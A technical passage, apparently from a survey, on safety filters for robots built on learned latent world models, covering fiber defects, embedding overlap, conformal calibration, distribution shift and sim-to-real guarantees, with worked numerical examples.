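But several networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car entering a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement barely changed, and Seo and colleagues' filter let the car hit an obstacle.

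After each step, Cao and Bansal compare the predicted embedding with the embedding of what the camera then records. They compute a radius q from recent prediction errors, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the lowest V within q of the next prediction. In the slippery zone, the errors rose sharply, q grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

This is a version of the basic step. If V had Lipschitz constant K with respect to embedding distance, its lowest value in the ball would be at least its value at the center minus K·q. Cao and Bansal don't need K because they use a program to search the ball for the embedding with the lowest value. The program may miss that embedding.

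Their theorem limits how often the true error exceeds the radius. With the settings used in their hardware tests, the error could still exceed the radius on up to 45% of time steps in a very long run, and even that limit holds only with 75% probability. They acknowledge that the method has no formal safety guarantee.

In the hardware tests, an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws with four filters, in 480 runs total. When they delayed the camera images by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the other three. In a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures once the world model no longer matched the simulation. But it often stalled and left the task unfinished.

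### Specifying a danger with a picture

These filters have a fixed notion of failure. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user define failure with an image while the robot is in use, for example a photograph of sweets lying on the part of a table that must stay clear. If z is the embedding of the current scene and z_c that of the user's image, the safety function is

h(z) = c − sim(z, z_c),

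where sim is cosine similarity and c is the similarity at which a scene counts as a failure. They set c by conformal calibration.

In a test with a simulated car, a filter that used the world model's own embeddings judged 48% of unsafe states safe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the *projector*, to transform the embeddings so that their similarity matched the real distance between the car's positions. The share of unsafe states judged safe fell to 8.2%. The useful notion of similarity thus came from the car's measured positions, and the world model had not learned it by itself.

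The projected embeddings were good for measuring closeness to the danger but poor for predicting it. When the filter used them throughout, its fallback policy kept the car safe for only 50.4% of starting states, compared with 92.4% with the original embeddings. The projector had discarded the car's heading, which doesn't change how far the car is from an obstacle but can affect whether it is about to hit it.

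On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, the filter kept the objects out of the forbidden region in more than 98% of recorded states. It also recognized a forbidden region halfway between two others, which three filters trained for fixed regions missed. Agrawal and colleagues needed 300 recordings labelled with the objects' positions to train the projector. The method is meant only for dangers that resemble images from the world model's training data.

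### Facts that never reach the embedding

All these filters assume that the embedding contains what matters for safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when it doesn't. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A filter that used colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter that used only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20, because wax can look similar at different temperatures.

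Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safe/unsafe label an embedding removes. Embeddings of the colour images removed 22%, and embeddings of the infrared images removed 80%. Ordinary accuracy reflects little of this difference. A classifier using the colour embeddings was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and unsafe moments counted equally, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

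They then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the colour embeddings still removed only 15% of the uncertainty, and the filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, usually earlier than necessary. The world model had apparently learned that lifting the pan makes it safer, without learning to estimate the pan's temperature.

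### A margin for the model's error

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, prove when a guarantee for embeddings also holds for the physical system. They start with a barrier function b(z) on the embeddings and a controller that, according to the latent model, never lets b fall too fast:

db/dt ≥ −α·b,

where α is a positive rate.

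Let γ be the largest error in the model's prediction of how fast the embedding changes. If b has Lipschitz constant L, b can fall up to L·γ faster than the model predicts. So b may drop below zero, but never below −L·γ/α if it starts above that level. At that level, the controller makes b rise at a rate of at least L·γ in the model, which is enough to cancel the error. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 per second and α = 2 per second, b never drops below −0.05 if it starts above that value.

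The filter keeps the embedding in a certain region. For this to keep the physical system safe, no unsafe state may have an embedding in that region, which Lutkus and colleagues assume. If an unsafe state shares its embedding with safe states, the region must therefore exclude them all, just as one unsafe state rules out a whole cell in a shield.

### The fiber defect

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure how much safety can vary among states that share an embedding. The *fiber* of an embedding z is the set of all states that the encoder maps to z. They choose one reference state s_z on each fiber. The *fiber defect* is the most that safety can fall below its value there:

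D(z) = largest value of h(s_z) − h(s) over all reachable states s on the fiber.

Suppose the encoder for the robot near the ledge keeps the robot's distance x from the edge but discards its speed v. With h = 2x − v and a stationary robot as the reference, the defect D is the robot's top speed. If that is 1 metre per second, D = 1 and the filter must keep the robot at least half a metre from the edge. If the speed has no limit, D is infinite and no distance is enough.

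The theorem has three conditions. The controller must enforce the limit on db/dt in the latent model, the defect must never exceed some finite D_max, and b(z) must be no higher than h at the reference state. If b starts at or above −L·γ/α, then at every later time

h(s) ≥ b(z) − D(z) ≥ −(L·γ/α + D_max).

The first step holds because the true state is at most D(z) less safe than the reference state. The second step uses the lower limit on b from Lutkus and colleagues.

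The final bound is negative, so it limits how unsafe the system can become but doesn't guarantee safety. To guarantee safety, engineers subtract both margins from b and check that the controller can enforce the stricter function. If it can, the original b stays at or above D_max, so h never falls below zero.

The Lipschitz calculation from the basic step also works within each fiber, but it uses the distance between physical states, because the distance between their embeddings is zero. If h changes by at most L_F per unit of physical distance between states on one fiber, and those states are at most ρ apart, the defect is at most L_F·ρ.

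### An exact model that misses the danger

A small latent-model error γ says nothing about the fiber defect. Mootz and colleagues prove this with a system that has just two variables, x and y. The encoder keeps x and discards y, so z = x. The system follows

dx/dt = u and dy/dt = x − a·y,

where u is the control input and a determines whether y is stable. In their numerical example, the safety function is

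h = 1 − x − 0.5y.

Suppose a = −1, u = 0 and x = 0. Then x never changes, while y grows at a rate equal to its own size. If y starts at exactly 0, it stays there and h remains 1 forever. If it starts at 0.1, then after t seconds

h = 1 − 0.05·e^t.

This reaches zero after three seconds and is about −6.4 after five.

The embedding is 0 throughout both runs. The latent model predicts dz/dt = u, which is exactly right, so γ = 0. The barrier function b(z) = 1 − z stays at 1 and meets its condition. Cao and Bansal's filter would measure no prediction error. Any monitor that uses only embeddings and actions receives the same data from both runs, so it cannot distinguish them.

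The hidden variable may be harmless for a different choice of a. The table shows what the theorem guarantees if x = 0.5 and y starts between −0.5 and 0.8, with y = 0 as the reference. The barrier function equals 0.5 in every row.

| a | What happens to y | Fiber defect D | Guaranteed h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | stays at or below 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | stays below 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | can approach 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
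| 0.1 | can approach 5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| −1 | can grow without limit | infinite | none |

### Which hidden differences are harmless?

A hidden difference between two states can be harmless for several reasons:

- **It doesn't affect safety.** If h = 1 − x, the value of y is irrelevant.
- **It dies out.** With a positive a, the difference between two values of y shrinks over time.
- **Its effect on safety is limited.** If h can fall by at most 0.5 however large y becomes, engineers can subtract 0.5 from b and the rest of the guarantee holds.
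- **It shows up in the embedding later.** If dx/dt = u + c·y and c isn't zero, one can compute y from the motion of x as (dx/dt − u)/c. But if c is only 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured dx/dt becomes an error of 1 in y.

Control engineers call a system *detectable* if every difference that never shows up in the measurements shrinks to zero over time. Mootz and colleagues require this only of differences that affect h. They prove that for linear systems, in which all rates of change are weighted sums of the states and inputs, the defect is finite if this weaker condition holds, and no continuous function of the embedding can certify safety if it fails. The proof assumes that h is linear and that the part of the state visible in the embeddings stays bounded. It excludes borderline cases in which a hidden difference neither grows nor shrinks exponentially.

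For linear systems, engineers can check the condition from the equations before training a controller. They have no such equations for a robot arm with a soft bag, so they can use the theory to explain why its filter might fail, but they can't yet use it to rule out failure.

### A test on a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track extending 2 metres either side of the centre. Here h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position. They first used an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. In two runs with identical embeddings throughout, the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 seconds in one run and 9.0 seconds in the other.

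They then trained 60 neural-network encoders to turn the four numbers of the state into a two-number embedding. Half learned only to predict the motion and imitate an expert controller. The other half also had to make the cart's position easy to read from the embedding. One encoder from the first half let the cart leave the track, so they excluded that encoder. The table shows the results for α = 4 per second.

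| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to read out position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the position read from the embedding | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average latent-model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable margin | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A margin is usable if b can exceed the two error margins combined, so that the bound certifies at least some embeddings. States with nearly the same embedding can differ in their distance from the centre of the track by 1.6 metres when the defect is 0.803, and by about 6 cm when it is 0.032. The latent-model error was slightly larger for the better encoders, so choosing encoders by that error alone would not have favoured them.

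The number of encoders with a usable margin depends on α. At α = 1, only 3 of the 30 position-trained encoders had one, and no plain encoder had one at any α tested. All 59 remaining encoders kept the cart on the track, so the test compares what engineers could hope to prove about them rather than how safely they behaved. Mootz and colleagues estimated the defects from samples, which can miss the worst state on a fiber. The encoders received the true state, whereas a robot with a camera would have only images.

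### Caution has a price

Engineers can make a filter with poor embeddings safer by making it more cautious. Kim and colleagues tried this with a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. The filter predicts the probability of a spill over the next 16 steps. A world model with only a colour camera put this probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A world model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper underestimated the risk this way only once in 50 runs.

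They then used conformal calibration to lower each filter's threshold until it was expected to miss about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow up to 24%. In new runs with a full bottle, the arm spilled rice 14% of the time with either filter. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch let the arm pour in 60% of runs and the camera-only filter in 18%.

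### Measuring the overlap

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions an encoder forces a filter to refuse. They use recorded *transitions*, each with an embedding, an action and a label for whether the outcome was safe. They group transitions with similar embeddings and actions into cells, because no two recorded embeddings are exactly alike. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

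The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter making one decision per cell can refuse while accepting none of the recorded unsafe ones. Suppose one cell contains 40 safe transitions, a second contains 50 safe and one unsafe, and a third contains 10 safe and nine unsafe. The filter must refuse everything in the second and third cells, which hold 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60%. Unlike the fiber defect, the overlap can be computed without knowing the true state or a graded h.

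Their test used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block stood in one of seven places. The encoders received the ball's position and velocity, along with camera images that showed the block. The filter checked five pushes at a time and, if it rejected them, made the ball brake. A set of five pushes was a *hazard* if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random pushes.

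They compared three ways of getting embeddings for the filter:

- **The planner's latent** comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The planner that steers the ball uses the same embeddings.
- **The jointly trained latent** comes from the same kind of world model, which also had to predict the safety labels during training.
- **The safety latent** comes from a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

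They trained the same kind of small classifier on each and set its threshold so that it should accept 2% of hazards. They also built 600 *scene pairs*. The scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, which makes the same pushes safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
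| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs in the same cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs the filter told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The planner's latent representation retained almost no information about the block. The two scenes of a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer together in that representation than scenes from different pairs. The filter refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair.

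All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the one on the planner's latent accepted 15% of those caused by the block. Calibration controlled the average acceptance rate over all hazards, most of which involved walls. It did not separately limit the rate for block hazards, the one kind that the encoder had discarded.

Mootz and colleagues then let the planner steer the ball to goals it could reach. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of them, but it hit a wall in 37% of all episodes and the block in 11%. When the filter used the safety latent, the ball again reached 72% of the goals, while wall collisions fell to 6% and block collisions to 1%. The filters that used the planner's latent and the jointly trained latent also prevented most collisions, but they stopped the ball so often that it reached only 39% and 32% of the goals.

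Overlap doesn't fully explain the refusals. The jointly trained latent had slightly less overlap than the planner's latent, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions. A filter given the true state, including the block's position, refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the safety latent. The true state contains everything the filter needs, so part of the safety latent's advantage must be that it makes safe and unsafe actions easier for a small classifier to separate.

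The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of groups of embeddings lowered it to about 85%, 80% and 37%. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so a low figure by itself isn't evidence of safety. Engineers can still use the overlap to compare encoders at the same resolution.

A separate encoder can recover only what the camera records, such as the block. The maze results also come from one environment and one world model, and each of the first two latents comes from one training run. The 2% limit applies to random pushes like those in the recordings, and Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the limit to actions a planner chooses.

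## Can statistical calibration replace a trusted distance?

Mootz and colleagues set the threshold of each maze filter so that the filter should accept about 2% of hazards. *Conformal calibration* adds a guarantee to this kind of adjustment. It uses held-out data to set a threshold at which the filter does not exceed a chosen error rate on new data of the same kind.

### Setting a threshold from unsafe cases

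Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use this method to tune warning systems. For a filter that accepts or refuses actions, it works as follows:

1. **Collect unsafe cases.** Suppose the engineers have 19 recordings of a robot going over a ledge, none of which they used for training.
2. **Score them.** The filter gives each case its usual safety score, where higher means safer. Most of the scores are low, but the three highest are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.
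3. **Set the threshold.** The filter accepts a new case only if its score is above 0.4.

If a new unsafe case is of the same kind as the 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It ranks first with probability 1/20, so the filter accepts at most 5% of new unsafe cases. With a threshold of 0.3, an accepted case could rank first or second, so the limit would be 10%. In general, a threshold at the k-th highest of n unsafe scores gives a limit of k/(n + 1). *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same rank argument.

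Limiting missed warnings to 2% of unsafe situations normally takes at least 49 unsafe cases. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning system that uses only the order of the scores can meet this limit with fewer cases only by raising more false alarms. With 19 cases, it must raise false alarms in at least 60% of safe situations.

The argument uses no distance between states and no Lipschitz constant, and the score doesn't have to be accurate. Luo and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms for 11% of successful ones. When they replaced the network's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate rose to 90–95%. A random score is unrelated to safety, so a filter that accepts only 5% of unsafe cases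 also accepts only about 5% of safe ones.

With a good score, a calibrated warning can raise few false alarms. In a test on recorded city driving, Luo and colleagues calibrated a collision warning on 50 to 70 dangerous situations, and the false alarm rate stayed well below 1%.

The guarantee depends on which cases the engineers calibrate on. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its thresholds using only successful runs of a two-armed robot. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, but not the share of failures that go unnoticed.

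### What "the same kind" means

The new case must be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of all the cases together is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but successive images from one drive are not, because each resembles the one before. Luo and colleagues therefore took only one trajectory from each recorded scene. Kim and colleagues, who calibrated the filter for the rice bottle, treated each whole trajectory as one case and scored each spill by the highest spill probability the world model had predicted for it.

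The guarantee still holds if unsafe cases become more or less common after calibration, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe cases. But the mixture of unsafe cases must stay the same. For example, a threshold calibrated on nineteen falls on a dry floor provides no guarantee for a wet floor.

New cases may depend on each other even when each is exchangeable with the calibration cases. If a warning system misses one danger in a snowstorm, it may well miss the next. Luo and colleagues argue that this dependence matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found little sign of clustering in their driving data, but they had kept one trajectory per scene and shuffled the scenes, so their test couldn't detect clusters within a single drive.

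### An average over what?

The 5% limit is an average in two ways. First, it averages over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. If their 19 cases are unusually easy to recognize, the threshold will be too low. If the cases are independent, the chance that the filter's true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. To be 95% sure that this filter misses at most 5% of unsafe cases, the engineers need 59 unsafe cases for calibration, with the threshold set at the highest score.

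Second, the limit applies to the average miss rate across all kinds of hazard. Suppose a tenth of all dangerous situations happen in rain. A warning system that misses half of those and none of the others has a miss rate of 5%, so it meets the limit. One maze filter met its overall limit in this way while accepting many of the hazards caused by the block.

Engineers can calibrate separately for each group. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the guarantee then holds within each one. To set a 5% limit for rain, the engineers need at least 19 dangerous situations in rain, and they must have thought of rain as a group. If the system can't tell which group a new case belongs to, it can use the strictest threshold. But if its score barely reflects the hazard, that threshold will make it refuse nearly everything.

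Conformal calibration can't guarantee safety in a single case, however the cases are grouped. For example, it can't show that a particular robot in front of a particular ledge is safe with 95% probability. The certified radius h/L does apply to a particular state, so engineers who use calibration to avoid needing L give up that guarantee.

### Distances between distributions

Exchangeability is itself a demanding form of similarity because it requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones, whereas the basic step only requires two states to be close. If the distributions differ slightly, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how far apart they are.

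The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. One such event is that the filter accepts an unsafe case. Suppose calibration limits its probability to 2%, and the unsafe cases met in use are at a total variation distance of 0.05 from those used for calibration. The failure rate in use is then at most

2% + 5% = 7%.

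*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof of this bound. The engineers would have to refuse everything to keep the rate below 5% at this distance.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a bound that also holds when the calibration cases come from different distributions. For independent cases, the loss is up to twice their average distance from the new case, so the same numbers give about 12%. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving more weight to calibration cases they trust, such as those recorded recently or nearby, but to choose the weights they must again judge which situations are alike. Low weights also leave less data to calibrate on, and if all the weights are zero, the filter must refuse everything.

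Total variation can be far too strict. Suppose the engineers calibrate with a camera 1 metre above the floor and then use one a millimetre higher. If no image from one height is identical to any from the other, the distance is 1, the largest possible, and the bound is useless. Total variation treats all different images as equally far apart, like the distance that is always 1 between different states.

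The Wasserstein distance, which also appears in bisimulation metrics, takes into account how far the cases have moved. In the camera example it is small if the images are close. But it needs a metric to measure those movements, and a small movement limits the failure rate only if the filter's score can't change much over it. The bound of Correia and Louizos is

average loss ≤ (highest density of the calibration scores) × (Wasserstein distance between the scores),

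where the average covers all possible target rates. Suppose the score changes by at most 2 per metre and every case moves by 1 cm. The scores then move by at most 0.02. If no more than 2% of the calibration scores lie in any interval of length 0.01, the density is at most 2 and the average loss is at most 4 percentage points. The loss at one particular target, such as 2%, can be larger.

Engineers therefore again need a Lipschitz constant and a choice of metric. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) also bounds the loss by a Wasserstein distance, and engineers need the same two things if they want to derive that distance from a change in the states.

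Engineers can avoid both by comparing the scores directly. A threshold's guarantee depends only on the share of scores above it. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest difference in this share between the two environments at any threshold, and it can't exceed the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance supports a 90% guarantee and total variation can't. But to measure it for a safety filter, engineers need scores of unsafe cases from the new environment, so they must already have collected failures there.

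Other methods use an *f-divergence*, one of a family of measures, including total variation, that compare how probable each outcome is under the two distributions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on simulated trajectories and makes the threshold strict enough for every distribution within a given divergence ε of the simulator. The guarantee doesn't cover real systems that do things the simulator can never produce.

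*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested an earlier version of the method on a simulated robot arm, and Zhao and colleagues tested the later version on simulated drone swarms. They acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly in advance. Total variation is no easier to obtain. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without knowing the probability densities. An engineer who assumes a value for ε is in much the same position as one who assumes a value for L.

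### From simulation to reality

Engineers often train a policy in a simulator and then have to decide whether it is safe on the real machine. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, make this decision without measuring how far the simulator is from reality. They assume an older, safe policy is already running on the real machine and use its recorded runs to estimate what the new policy would do.

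Suppose the old policy brakes half the time in some state, and the new one would brake 90% of the time. A recorded step in which the robot braked then gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one in which it drove on gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The method multiplies the weights along each run, scales the run's recorded penalty for unsafe behaviour by the product, and averages the results over all runs. On average, this estimate equals the new policy's expected penalty on the real machine. The engineers deploy the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on the expected penalty is within their limit.

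A poor simulator produces candidates that take more real data to approve, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. The relevant similarity is between the two policies' action probabilities, which the engineers can compute exactly. If the policies differ a lot, the weights become extreme. Ten braking steps in a row would give a weight of about 360.

The proof assumes that no weight exceeds a known maximum. The method caps larger weights, which can make a dangerous policy look safer than it is. The proof also assumes that the costs are bounded, that the first policy is safe, and that the engineers don't use the current policy's real data to train or choose the candidate.

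To allow any number of updates, Tangri and Calliess divide a total failure probability into portions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With a total of 5%, the first three portions are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The chance of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is then at most 5%. A policy within the limit can still have accidents, because the limit applies to its average cost.

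Engineers can also compare the simulator with reality directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs a few trials in both and uses the differences to correct a large number of simulated trials, which reduces the real testing needed for a similar bound by over 20–25%. That bound covers average performance. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* bounds the gap between a mathematical model and a more realistic simulator at every state, with a chosen confidence. The method needs a Lipschitz constant to extend this bound from sampled states to all the others.

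### From one task to another

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train an agent called the guide to move around safely in one simulated environment, then use it to protect a second agent that learns a task in another. They prove that the guide stays safe in the second environment if it was safe under all dynamics within a distance δ of those it trained on, and the new dynamics are within that distance. The two environments may describe states differently, but translating between them must not merge states in which the same behaviour has different expected safety costs.

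In practice, they add random noise to the guide's actions during training, instead of computing δ, to make the guide robust to a wider range of dynamics. They then test each guide with 64 combinations of mass and friction, ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original values. The table gives the cost of unsafe behaviour under the worst combination.

| Weight of the noise in training | One hazard | Five hazards | Eight hazards and eight movable obstacles |
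|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 96 | 859 |
| Cost limit in training | 5 | 8 | 25 |

Noise sometimes helped enormously and sometimes made things worse, and only guides for the simplest environment met their limit. Zubia and colleagues warn against concluding which amount of noise is best, because the results come from a single batch of guides. In another test, with a heavy robot on a slippery floor, a robust guide kept a learning agent's excess cost near zero from the start. The theorem explains why robustness should transfer, but without δ we can't use it to tell which guide is robust enough.

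### When the agent changes its own data

An agent can break exchangeability just by updating its policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that shares the road with a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays more than a distance r from it. The engineers calibrate r so that the pedestrian stays within r of the predicted path in 90% of runs.

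While the car stays far away, the pedestrian hardly reacts, and calibration gives a small radius. The car uses that radius to drive closer, and the pedestrian steps aside further than in the calibration runs. In a simulation with 1,000 runs per update, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the radius fell to nearly zero after early updates. The 90% guarantee had failed, though this doesn't mean that the car hit the pedestrian, who was moving away from it.

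Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin for the change in policy. If q is the newly calibrated radius, the next one must be at least

q + β·(largest change in the car's controls),

where β limits how much the pedestrian's path can change in response. With this margin, the share stayed at its 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. But β depends on Lipschitz constants for the car's motion and the pedestrian's reactions, and nobody can derive the second from physics. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of margin for controllers that respond to the state at each moment.

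If the agent's actions don't change how its surroundings respond, the engineers need only the policies' action probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one by capping each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Here β is a setting, not a property of pedestrians. Suppose the safe policy drives on 10% of the time and the new one 60%. With β = 2, the cap for driving on is 20%, while braking stays at 40%. After rescaling, the robot drives on a third of the time.

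Prinster and colleagues start with a small cap, β, and raise it until the estimated risk, with an allowance for the next case, would exceed the tolerance. They do this because choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. In a simulated design task, a language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. Adding the cap let the engineers control this share. The method worked best with tolerances above 60%, which are far too high for a machine that can hurt someone.

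This guarantee is also an average, and it requires the distribution of situations the agent meets to stay the same. It also assumes exact weights, but computing them would require going through every possible order of the data, so the software approximates them. Guo, Prinster and colleagues point out in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) that an average can hide large variation. For example, a 5% average risk can come from a one-in-ten chance of deploying a policy whose risk is 50%. They bound the probability of choosing a policy that exceeds the tolerance, but they prove the bound only as the number of rounds approaches infinity, so the early rounds have no guarantee.

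*Adaptive* conformal methods assume even less about how the data change. They make the threshold stricter after each error and relax it slightly after each success. As Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note, these methods guarantee an average error rate over time. A long-run rate of 2% allows 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, even if all 200 fall in the first icy week.

These methods also have to observe their errors. Observing a wrong prediction may do no harm, and Cao and Bansal's filter uses prediction errors to adjust its radius. But if a filter accepts an unsafe action, the method can't detect that its threshold was too low until the robot has gone over the ledge.
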